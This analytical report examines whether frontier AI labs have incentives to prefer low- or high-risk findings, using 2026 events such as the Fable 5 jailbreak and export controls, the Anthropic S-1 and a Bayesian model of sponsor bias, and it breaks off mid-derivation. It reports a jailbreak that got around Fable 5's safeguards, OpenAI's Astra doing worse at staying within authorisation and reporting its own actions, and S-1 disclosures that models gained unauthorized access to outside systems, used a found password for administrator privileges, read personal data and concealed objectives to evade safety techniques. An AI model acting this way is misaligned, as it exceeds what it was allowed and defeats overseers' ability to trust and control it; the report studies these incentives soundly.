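OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to models, and neither can sell a model that it has judged too dangerous to release. A finding of low risk removes that obstacle. It can also keep officials from intervening, make the lab easier to insure, reassure business customers and make a new law look unnecessary. These benefits are more direct than those of alarming people, and events in 2026 showed what a lab can lose without them.

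### Passing a lab's own release rules

Frontier labs write their own rules about what they must establish before releasing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for risk reports and outside review of them. Because no American regulator has to approve a model first, such rules are the main formal obstacle to a launch, and the people who apply them work for the company that wants to sell the model. A finding of low risk lets the lab release the model on schedule instead of delaying it or adding safeguards that make it a worse product.

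Anthropic has described facing this choice with Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. It launched the model with a very broad biology classifier, an automated filter that blocked many harmless questions along with the hazardous ones. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

The safeguards against hacking were also expensive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It set the filters to block requests it knew were probably benign, and it expected this to frustrate users. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it said carried real costs with those customers. A finding that the model had no dangerous skills would have spared Anthropic most of this. The company instead reported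 that the underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. So the incentive to find low risk did not decide the result in that case, although the result also advertised the model.

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). It expected the model to do more complex work with less human help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release Astra. The headline of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes its explanation. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether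 the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other concerned how it reported its own actions.

OpenAI shelved a model because of its own unfavourable finding, which is good evidence that it would have preferred a favourable one. The decision is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product. Altman had also spoken in favour of a slowdown two weeks earlier, and shelving a model gave him an example to cite. The case also doesn't show how often labs give in to the incentive to find low risk. If employees reran a borderline test until a model passed, or read an ambiguous result generously, the public would see only an ordinary launch.

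### The export controls of June 2026

A lab can meet its own rules and still lose its product if the government disagrees. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework under which the federal government could vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

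A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and had heard no objection.

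On the evening of June 11, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told senior officials that its researchers had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials say they spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

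The Commerce Department's letter placed both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

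The two sides gave different accounts of why this happened. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then issued the controls reluctantly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request seriously enough, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to fix anything. The official and the source also disagreed about whether someone at Anthropic had said that Amodei was away at a wellness retreat.

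Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier labs.

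Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested that claim and reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

The lab had a very large commercial stake in this low-risk finding, because its two best products were offline while it did the work. But outsiders can easily check the finding, since they can run many of the same models. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its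 old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both opinions support Anthropic's account, but neither is fully independent of it, because Moussouris received the report from Anthropic and the public learned of the testers' opinion through Anthropic's own post.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.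 The Commerce Department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic's commitments were more specific. It would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

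Two investors told the Financial Times that the interruption slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June before the company rebounded, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, Michael Aaron Cody argued that the order had given OpenAI an advantage and done little for security.

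A report by Amazon about vulnerabilities in one Anthropic product triggered the dispute, and Anthropic argued throughout that the danger was small. The episode therefore shows that a high-risk finding about a lab's own model can do the lab serious harm once officials believe it. It is much weaker evidence that general warnings about AI harm the lab that makes them.

Anthropic's earlier warnings may still have made things worse. The company had restricted Mythos over fears of cyberattacks, and an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A policy expert told Fox Business that the administration will be tough on a company that leads the conversation about AI safety and then seems reluctant to address a safety concern. The Pentagon had also already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it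 refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the controls. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic specifically or reflected extreme caution about national security.

Whatever the cause, other labs now have to consider the government's reaction before a launch. The official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, although the June order had made vetting voluntary. That month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". A lab in this position benefits from evidence that its model falls below the level that worries officials.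 Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic instead committed to more openness, though it did so as part of getting its products back.

### Liability, insurance and customers

If an AI model helps to cause a disaster and the victims sue, an internal study that predicted the harm would help them show that the lab could have foreseen it. A careful study that found little danger would help the lab show that it had taken reasonable care. So a lab has a legal reason to prefer reassuring results and, worse, to avoid studying some risks at all.

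Good evidence that catastrophic incidents are unlikely should also make it easier for a frontier lab to buy insurance. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Any estimate of how much a lab could save through easier access to insurance would be a guess.

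Business customers have more obvious ways to respond. The S-1 says that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon could lead them to delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra protection in their contracts. They would be reacting to a government label rather than to research, but a finding of misalignment would presumably put them off too.

A prospectus is an odd place to look for a lab's preferences, because the law encourages companies to disclose dangers in it. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company hid, but have a much weaker case if the filing disclosed it. Nolan calls Anthropic's list of dangers, which includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company about to sell shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the same filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats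 the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The two judgements are compatible, because Nolan compares the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic usually says. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic gave investors a milder account than it gives the public, even though the law encourages a frightening one. That would count against the theory that labs talk about catastrophe to impress investors.

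Investors may well prefer findings of low risk. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes thought the large labs could gain by looking like the safest bet. But in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, he also advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models.

### The political price of a warning

Public warnings can also draw political criticism. On October 5, 2026, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of his "alarmist approach". Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Moreno could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product that he said might lead to their extinction. Moreno cited Coxon's resignation and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go very badly. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher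 at Anthropic, who had said there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Moreno wanted to hear more about how the technology could defend the country against such threats. President Trump had already dismissed the labs' calls for regulation in September and mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel".

Anthropic told investors that this hostility could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 describes criticism of its positions by influential politicians and lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for employees. Many risks listed in such filings never happen, but the Pentagon had in fact blacklisted Anthropic. In August a federal district court ruled that the government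 had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation the following month, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

The Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use the models, and Moreno objected to public statements. Neither he nor the president attacked a particular study. But a lab employee who sees a colleague's estimate quoted in a senator's letter has some evidence of how politicians in Washington may react to an alarming result. Nobody in the administration was likely to punish a reassuring one.

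Anthropic says it expects to keep speaking out. It may sincerely believe the warnings, or it may expect to gain more from them than it loses, and we cannot tell which from the size of the political damage. Even if the warnings bring a lab the benefits that critics describe, the political damage makes the net benefit considerably smaller.

### What the labs have lobbied for

A reassuring finding can help a lab persuade legislators that voluntary measures are enough. Lobbying is some evidence of whether labs want this outcome, and better evidence than an interview, because a lab that asks for a specific legal change has to operate under the resulting law.

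In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews were about regulatory capture, which the researchers took to include both rules that an industry has weakened and rules that protect established companies from competitors. Most of the experts worried about too little regulation rather than too much. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, rules that apply to businesses using a model but not to its developer, and industry self-regulation. One described attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

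The experts also described how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. The last two matter most for research on risk. These were outsiders' opinions about an industry that includes cloud providers and trade associations as well as labs, and most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American policy yet.

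The labs disagreed over California's SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other labs already followed. OpenAI had written to Governor Gavin Newsom in August, asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

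OpenAI and Anthropic differed in the same way over federal policy. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that labs cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws a few months later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt. In June 2026, as the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

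OpenAI's requests in 2025 would have been easier to defend if models looked manageable, so low-risk findings were probably more useful to OpenAI in those debates than to Anthropic. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence that it favors strict rules than it may appear, because Anthropic said it was already doing most of what the bill required.

A lab's opposition to one bill does not prove that it wants reassuring research, because it may still hope that another bill will protect it from competitors. Altman proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In its statement of June 12, Anthropic objected to the order against its models but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Neither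 company was necessarily being inconsistent, since Altman may have changed his mind and a lab can reasonably accept a power in one form and reject it in another.

A single vote or letter does reveal little, as the objection says. But a lab that wants a moat cannot control what officials do with high-risk findings. Evidence that models like Mythos are dangerous could support a law that burdens every frontier developer, including those that would find it hardest to comply. In June 2026 the same kind of evidence supported an order against Anthropic alone. A lab that opposes every proposed binding rule has no moat to gain from such evidence, and it probably prefers low-risk findings when it talks to legislators. If a lab backs some rules and fights others, the finding it prefers depends on which rule legislators are considering.

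## How the preferred finding changes with the claim, the audience and the lab

"AI risk" covers several claims, and a lab can want some of them to be true and others to be false. Researchers might study whether AI will become dangerous over the coming decades, whether a particular model can break into computer systems, or whether a chatbot gave its users harmful advice last week. The answer to one of these questions may have no bearing on the others. So the labs have no single preferred conclusion about AI risk, but their preference on some of the claims is fairly clear.

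The table below lists five claims separately. The analysis is this report's own, based on the incentives already described, and the confidence ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Claim | Finding a lab probably prefers | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general will become dangerous | High risk for some labs and audiences, low risk for others | Warnings can build a reputation or support a useful rule, but they can also bring political trouble and stricter oversight | Low |
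| This model is highly capable | Yes | Customers and investors pay for capability | High for ordinary skills, low for skills such as hacking that might lead officials to intervene |
| This model is safe to release under our safeguards | Yes | The lab can sell access without delay | High |
| A rival's or open-weight model is dangerous | Yes, if the lab keeps its own weights private | Customers and legislators may turn against the rival | Moderate, because alarm can spread to the whole industry |
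| Our products cause harm today | No | Harm brings lawsuits and drives customers away | High |

Most of the public argument about hype concerns the first claim, where it is hardest to tell which finding the labs prefer. On the third and fifth claims, a frontier lab is in much the same position as a drug company, and a reader can guess the direction of bias in the same way. Evidence of present harms rarely helps a lab sell its models. For example, ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) mentions that, according to police officials in Philadelphia, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation that July.

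On the fourth claim, a lab gains from evidence that a competitor is reckless only if the audience can tell the two companies apart, since the evidence could otherwise hurt both. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any lab's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke "sweeping regulatory responses".

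One result can also bear on two claims. In June 2026, Anthropic showed that its competitors' models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. This made the competitors look no safer than Anthropic, but Anthropic needed the finding mainly to show that its own model added little danger.

### A dangerous technology in careful hands

A lab can say without contradiction that the technology is dangerous and that the lab itself handles it safely. Suppose five labs train frontier models. Four are careless, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The fifth is careful and has a 0.5% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.995), or about 19%. The careful lab could correctly publish both an alarming 19% for the industry and a reassuring 0.5% for itself.

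Those numbers are invented, but Anthropic's public position is similar. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the constitution that the company wrote for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic calls building a potentially dangerous technology a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have labs focused on safety at the frontier. In his November essay, Amodei says that the risk depends heavily on the people who build and govern AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, who builds the technology matters more if it is more dangerous.

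A high estimate of the general risk and a low estimate for the lab's own product can both favour the lab. A reader who believes that labs exaggerate risk, and so lowers every estimate they publish, might correct the first estimate in the right direction and the second in the wrong one. The claim that this lab's safeguards work much better than other labs' would explain the difference between the two estimates, so it needs the closest examination.

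The position also suggests that a lab like Anthropic would find it most convenient for the general estimate to fall somewhere in the middle. If catastrophe were nearly certain, no amount of care could justify building the technology, and if the risk were negligible, nobody would pay extra for a careful lab. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also warned against "doomerism" and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. A sincere person who found the evidence mixed might say the same, so this is not a sign of bias. But if self-interest did affect such estimates, it could raise low ones as well as reduce high ones.

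The January essay also contains a passage that fits the position less well. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports that Amodei named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. Quartz nevertheless read the essay as partly a positioning statement. The essay can be both awkward for Anthropic and a way of positioning it, because a warning about AI companies does Anthropic little harm if readers apply it to the others.

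### The prospectus of October 2026

In the S-1 prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic had to describe to potential investors the dangers it had spent the year warning the public about. The prospectus shows how the company's account of risk changes with the audience, but because it is a statement rather than a study, it cannot show whether Anthropic's research is biased.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of how worried the company is about catastrophe, although the press paid most attention to it. The section took up 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX had used 38 pages out of more than 250, by Ortutay's count. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum's ran to 50,400 words, and that company makes quantum computers, which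 are not generally seen as a threat to human survival. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list also covers its hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments for computing and equipment, and its dependence on a few large customers.

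The wording of the sentence about extinction is more informative. Anthropic begins it with "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and then writes that sufficiently advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers and operators do not use appropriate safeguards. Anthropic attributes the worry to unnamed people, some of them its own staff, and presents the danger as depending on a lack of care. That condition fits the claim that a careful company can manage the technology.

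Anthropic's leaders have been much more direct outside the prospectus. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic's head of alignment quickly agreed in public that AI could very well kill everyone, according to Fortune (2026). That month Amodei wrote in his own name that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. The prospectus presents the head of alignment's view only as a concern that someone in the organization has raised.

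This is partly why Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down the danger. He points to its use of "the passive voice" and thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He is right about the sentence on extinction, but Anthropic was franker about things that had already gone wrong. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic softened this account by adding that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure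 their alignment might decline as a result.

Part of the difference comes from the law. The State of AI, a news site, argues that legal liability makes a prospectus more meaningful than the warnings Anthropic had given for years with little consequence for itself. But although the threat of a shareholder lawsuit encourages a company to disclose dangers, the threat of other lawsuits discourages it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic lists its own public statements about risk as a hazard, because they "may be used against us in litigation". A frank disclosure might protect the company from its shareholders and later help someone injured by its product to sue it.

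Chakravorti also complains that the filing treats each harm as a possible financial loss for Anthropic and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Some passages do read strangely for that reason. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that a flaw in one model could spread to later versions and become hard to detect. The warning ends with the possible damage to Anthropic's ability to deploy useful models. But a risk section exists to tell shareholders how they might lose money, so this focus doesn't show that the people who wrote the filing care only about money.

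Stanciuc reported that Anthropic described a political backlash in the filing, which gives investors a reason to want the company to warn people less. The founders also told prospective shareholders in the filing that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Their concern about danger is therefore a reason to buy the shares, though it might also cause the price to fall.

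The most important difference between the prospectus and the essays is in how they treat AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. In September, Amodei gave it as a reason to slow down. Mowshowitz calls this process "closing the loop" and reads the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also notes that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. These positions are compatible if Anthropic believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Still, the prospectus mainly explains why Anthropic needs the process, rather than why it is frightening, as the essay does. Karpf describes a similar contrast in the weeks around the September essay, when Anthropic was promoting a potential market worth $30 trillion.

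At least three explanations fit the milder tone of the prospectus. Anthropic may have told investors the truth and exaggerated the danger to the public, or told the public the truth and played the danger down to sell shares. The documents may also differ because they had different authors and purposes, since lawyers write cautiously and an essayist can give a personal view. Any of these would make the prospectus milder, so its tone cannot show which explanation is correct. Learning more would require comparing how several labs describe the same danger to the same kinds of audience. If every lab's filing is milder than its public statements, the difference probably comes from the lawyers.

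The success of the sale also doesn't show whether danger attracts investors. The shares began trading on November 19. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and that the price closed 17% higher on the first day. The warnings evidently did not scare buyers away. They may have made the company more attractive, or buyers may have skipped them and looked at its revenue.

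### Who in the lab prefers what

A lab is made up of people with different stakes, who may prefer different findings. Its founders may care about control and their place in history as well as money. Investors want growth. Sales staff want a model that customers can use without inconvenience, so they had reason to dislike the 30-day data rule for Fable 5. Mowshowitz mentions data retention among the problems behind what he considers a weak third quarter. Safety researchers can use a paper about a new danger to ask for more staff and computing power, which is harder after finding nothing. How strongly these motives affect the labs' research is a guess.

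Members of the same group can also disagree. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, yet it reported Fable 5's jailbreak to officials in June.

Mowshowitz says that a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the prospectus also warns that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Outsiders guessing which finding Anthropic prefers should therefore consider what its founders want more than what a typical shareholder would want. This makes the guess harder, because it is easier to predict what would raise profit than what a few individuals want.

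The clearest evidence of disagreement inside the labs appeared on November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want their companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees who knew what a release could involve said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought the executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

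OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed an early stage of training for one recent model to allow more security work.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer from the article what share of the staff agrees with them. But the article does show that employees and executives can want different results from the same safety test. An employee who fears a model may hope the test stops its release, while the executive responsible for revenue may hope the model passes.

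Employees of different labs may have more in common with each other than with their own managers. In July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a joint letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Coxon had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

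In an in-house study, researchers choose the tests and interpret the results, executives decide what happens to the model, and communications staff and lawyers may edit what the public reads. If the researchers lean towards alarm and the executives towards reassurance, there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. The researchers might look harder for dangers than for evidence of safety, and the executives might then withhold the most alarming result from readers.

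Mills also reports an idea that could weaken one of the more confident judgements in the table, that labs prefer a finding that a model is safe to release. Some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Then a finding that a model was too dangerous for general release would cost the lab less than it does now, and would give it a respectable reason to keep its best model to itself. Anthropic's spokesperson did not endorse the idea and said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". But if labs begin to earn most of their money this way, their preference for a finding of safety will become weaker.

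Labs also differ in which findings they prefer. A company that markets itself as careful has more use for evidence that AI is dangerous than one that publishes its model weights or has spent years dismissing the danger. A lab's preferences also change over time. Lansing points out that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 but had publicly opposed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Someone who inferred Anthropic's preferred finding in 2024 from its later support for SB 53 could easily get it wrong.

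### Which risks the labs study

Labs can influence what the public knows about AI risk without affecting the conclusion of any study, because they choose which studies to do. The food industry funded far more research on lack of exercise than on highly processed food, and each of those studies might have been honest. Bias in the choice of topics is easier to predict than bias in conclusions, because it is often clear which research is useful to a lab even when its preferred finding is unclear.

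*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers found the papers by searching the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and sorted them into 11 categories, two of which were empty.

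The largest category, with 31 papers, was about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models. Another 19 papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Ten were about robustness, which means behaving well on unusual inputs, and nine were about tests for dangerous capabilities. Only one was about creating a small example of a misbehaving model to study it. None dealt with the safety of several AI systems interacting, or with ways to limit the damage from a model that its developers do not trust.

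Delaney and colleagues also considered three reasons a company might have to study each topic: its reputation, present or future regulation, and making its products more useful. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people, so a company would have reason to work on it even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on deliberately misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design, and these topics seemed unlikely to become much more attractive to companies.

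The count is consistent with labs favouring research that helps their business, but it doesn't prove that they do. The second-largest category, interpretability, has a less obvious commercial use, though Delaney and colleagues note that it might help companies comply with rules requiring explainable AI decisions. But with three possible incentives to choose from, it is easy to explain almost any popular topic after the fact. Human feedback may also have attracted researchers because it was easy to study. A better test would compare the labs' choices with those of researchers who had similar skills but no company to please, as the Cochrane review compared sponsored trials with others.

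The count also leaves out unpublished work, which may be a large omission. A lab might keep a result secret because publishing it would help competitors or attackers. Delaney and colleagues looked at incentives partly to make up for this gap. They set aside the values of employees and founders because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics.

The balance in these figures has probably shifted since July 2024, but one of the empty categories has become much more important. Amodei's call to slow down rested partly on his fear of a swarm of AI agents, and during the period of the count the three labs published nothing on the safety of AI systems interacting with each other. A reader who had taken the lack of alarming papers as a sign of safety would have been misled, even if every paper the labs published was accurate. Delaney and colleagues concluded that the neglected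 topics might progress slowly without money or work from governments, charities and universities. These institutions can fill such gaps whether the labs prefer alarming or reassuring results.

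## What an unknown direction of bias does to the weight of a finding

Readers who distrust a sponsor usually discount the results it wanted and give extra credit to findings against its interest. Both habits depend on knowing which result the sponsor wanted.

Suppose a model's risk is either high or low, and an honest study gets the answer right 80% of the time. Honest studies will then report "high" 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% of the time if it is low, so a "high" report counts 4 to 1 in favour of high risk. A "low" report counts 4 to 1 in favour of low risk. Either report would take a reader from even odds to 80% confidence in its conclusion.

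Now suppose the lab prefers low-risk findings and dictates the result of half its studies, which report "low" whether the risk is high or low. Of every 100 studies, the 50 honest ones produce 40 "high" reports if the risk is high and 10 if it is low. A "high" report still favors high risk by 4 to 1, because it can only come from an honest study. The "low" reports include all 50 dictated studies, so there are 90 of them if the risk is low and 60 if it is high, and each favors low risk by only 1.5 to 1.

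Readers who don't know which conclusion the lab prefers might assume that, of 100 studies, 25 must report "high" risk whatever they find and 25 must report "low". If the risk is high, 40 of the 50 honest studies also report "high", for a total of 65. If the risk is low, 10 of them do, for a total of 35. A "high" report is therefore about 1.86 times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, and a "low" report favors low risk by the same ratio.

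| Share of studies forced to report "low" | Share forced to report "high" | Weight of a "high" report | Weight of a "low" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | None | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.86 to 1 | 1.86 to 1 |

In the bottom row, readers cannot tell which findings go against the lab's interest, so no finding deserves extra trust for doing so. An alarming report carries less than half the weight it has in the second row, while a reassuring report carries slightly more. In the third row, readers think the lab probably prefers reassurance, so alarming results regain part of their extra weight.

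If a reader starts at even odds and believes every report, they will be right 65% of the time in each of the bottom three rows. Knowing the direction of bias lets readers tell which reports deserve their confidence, though it doesn't make the reports more accurate.

The example also shows why it is wrong to dismiss a lab's research altogether. A critic may have plausible grounds for calling an alarming result hype and a reassuring one a cover-up, but that only justifies giving both results less weight. At a likelihood ratio of 1.86 to 1, a single report still moves a reader from 50% to 65%.

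### When the stake is a matter of degree

Most risk estimates fall along a range, and a sponsor can influence a result without dictating it. The accounting scholars Fischer and Verrecchia modeled this situation in 2000. In their model, a manager reports a company's earnings to investors who don't know whether the manager wants the share price to rise or fall. Jiang (2023), in *BA 932 Session 6 Costly Misreporting and Earnings Management*, simplifies the model by letting the manager observe the company's true value exactly. The same mathematics applies to a sponsor that knows the true risk and reports it to the public.

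Let v be the true risk, measured so that readers' best guess before the report is 0, and let σv² be its variance, which expresses how unsure they are. The sponsor reports r = v + b, where b is the bias it adds. Its stake, x, is the amount it gains when readers raise their estimate by one unit. The stake is positive if the sponsor profits from alarm and negative if it profits from reassurance. Only the sponsor knows x. Readers know its mean, μx, and its variance, σx², and that it is unrelated to the true risk. Bias has a cost of cb²/2, so large distortions are disproportionately expensive. For a lab, that cost might include the risk of exposure and the objections of its own staff. The sponsor chooses b to maximise

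x·E[v|r] − cb²/2

where E[v|r] is readers' estimate of the risk once they have seen the report. The solution takes three steps.

1. Suppose readers respond along a straight line, E[v|r] = α + βr. The number β is the weight they give the report, or how far their estimate moves when the report moves by one unit.
2. One more unit of bias brings the sponsor βx and costs it cb. The sponsor adds bias until the two are equal, which gives b = βx/c.
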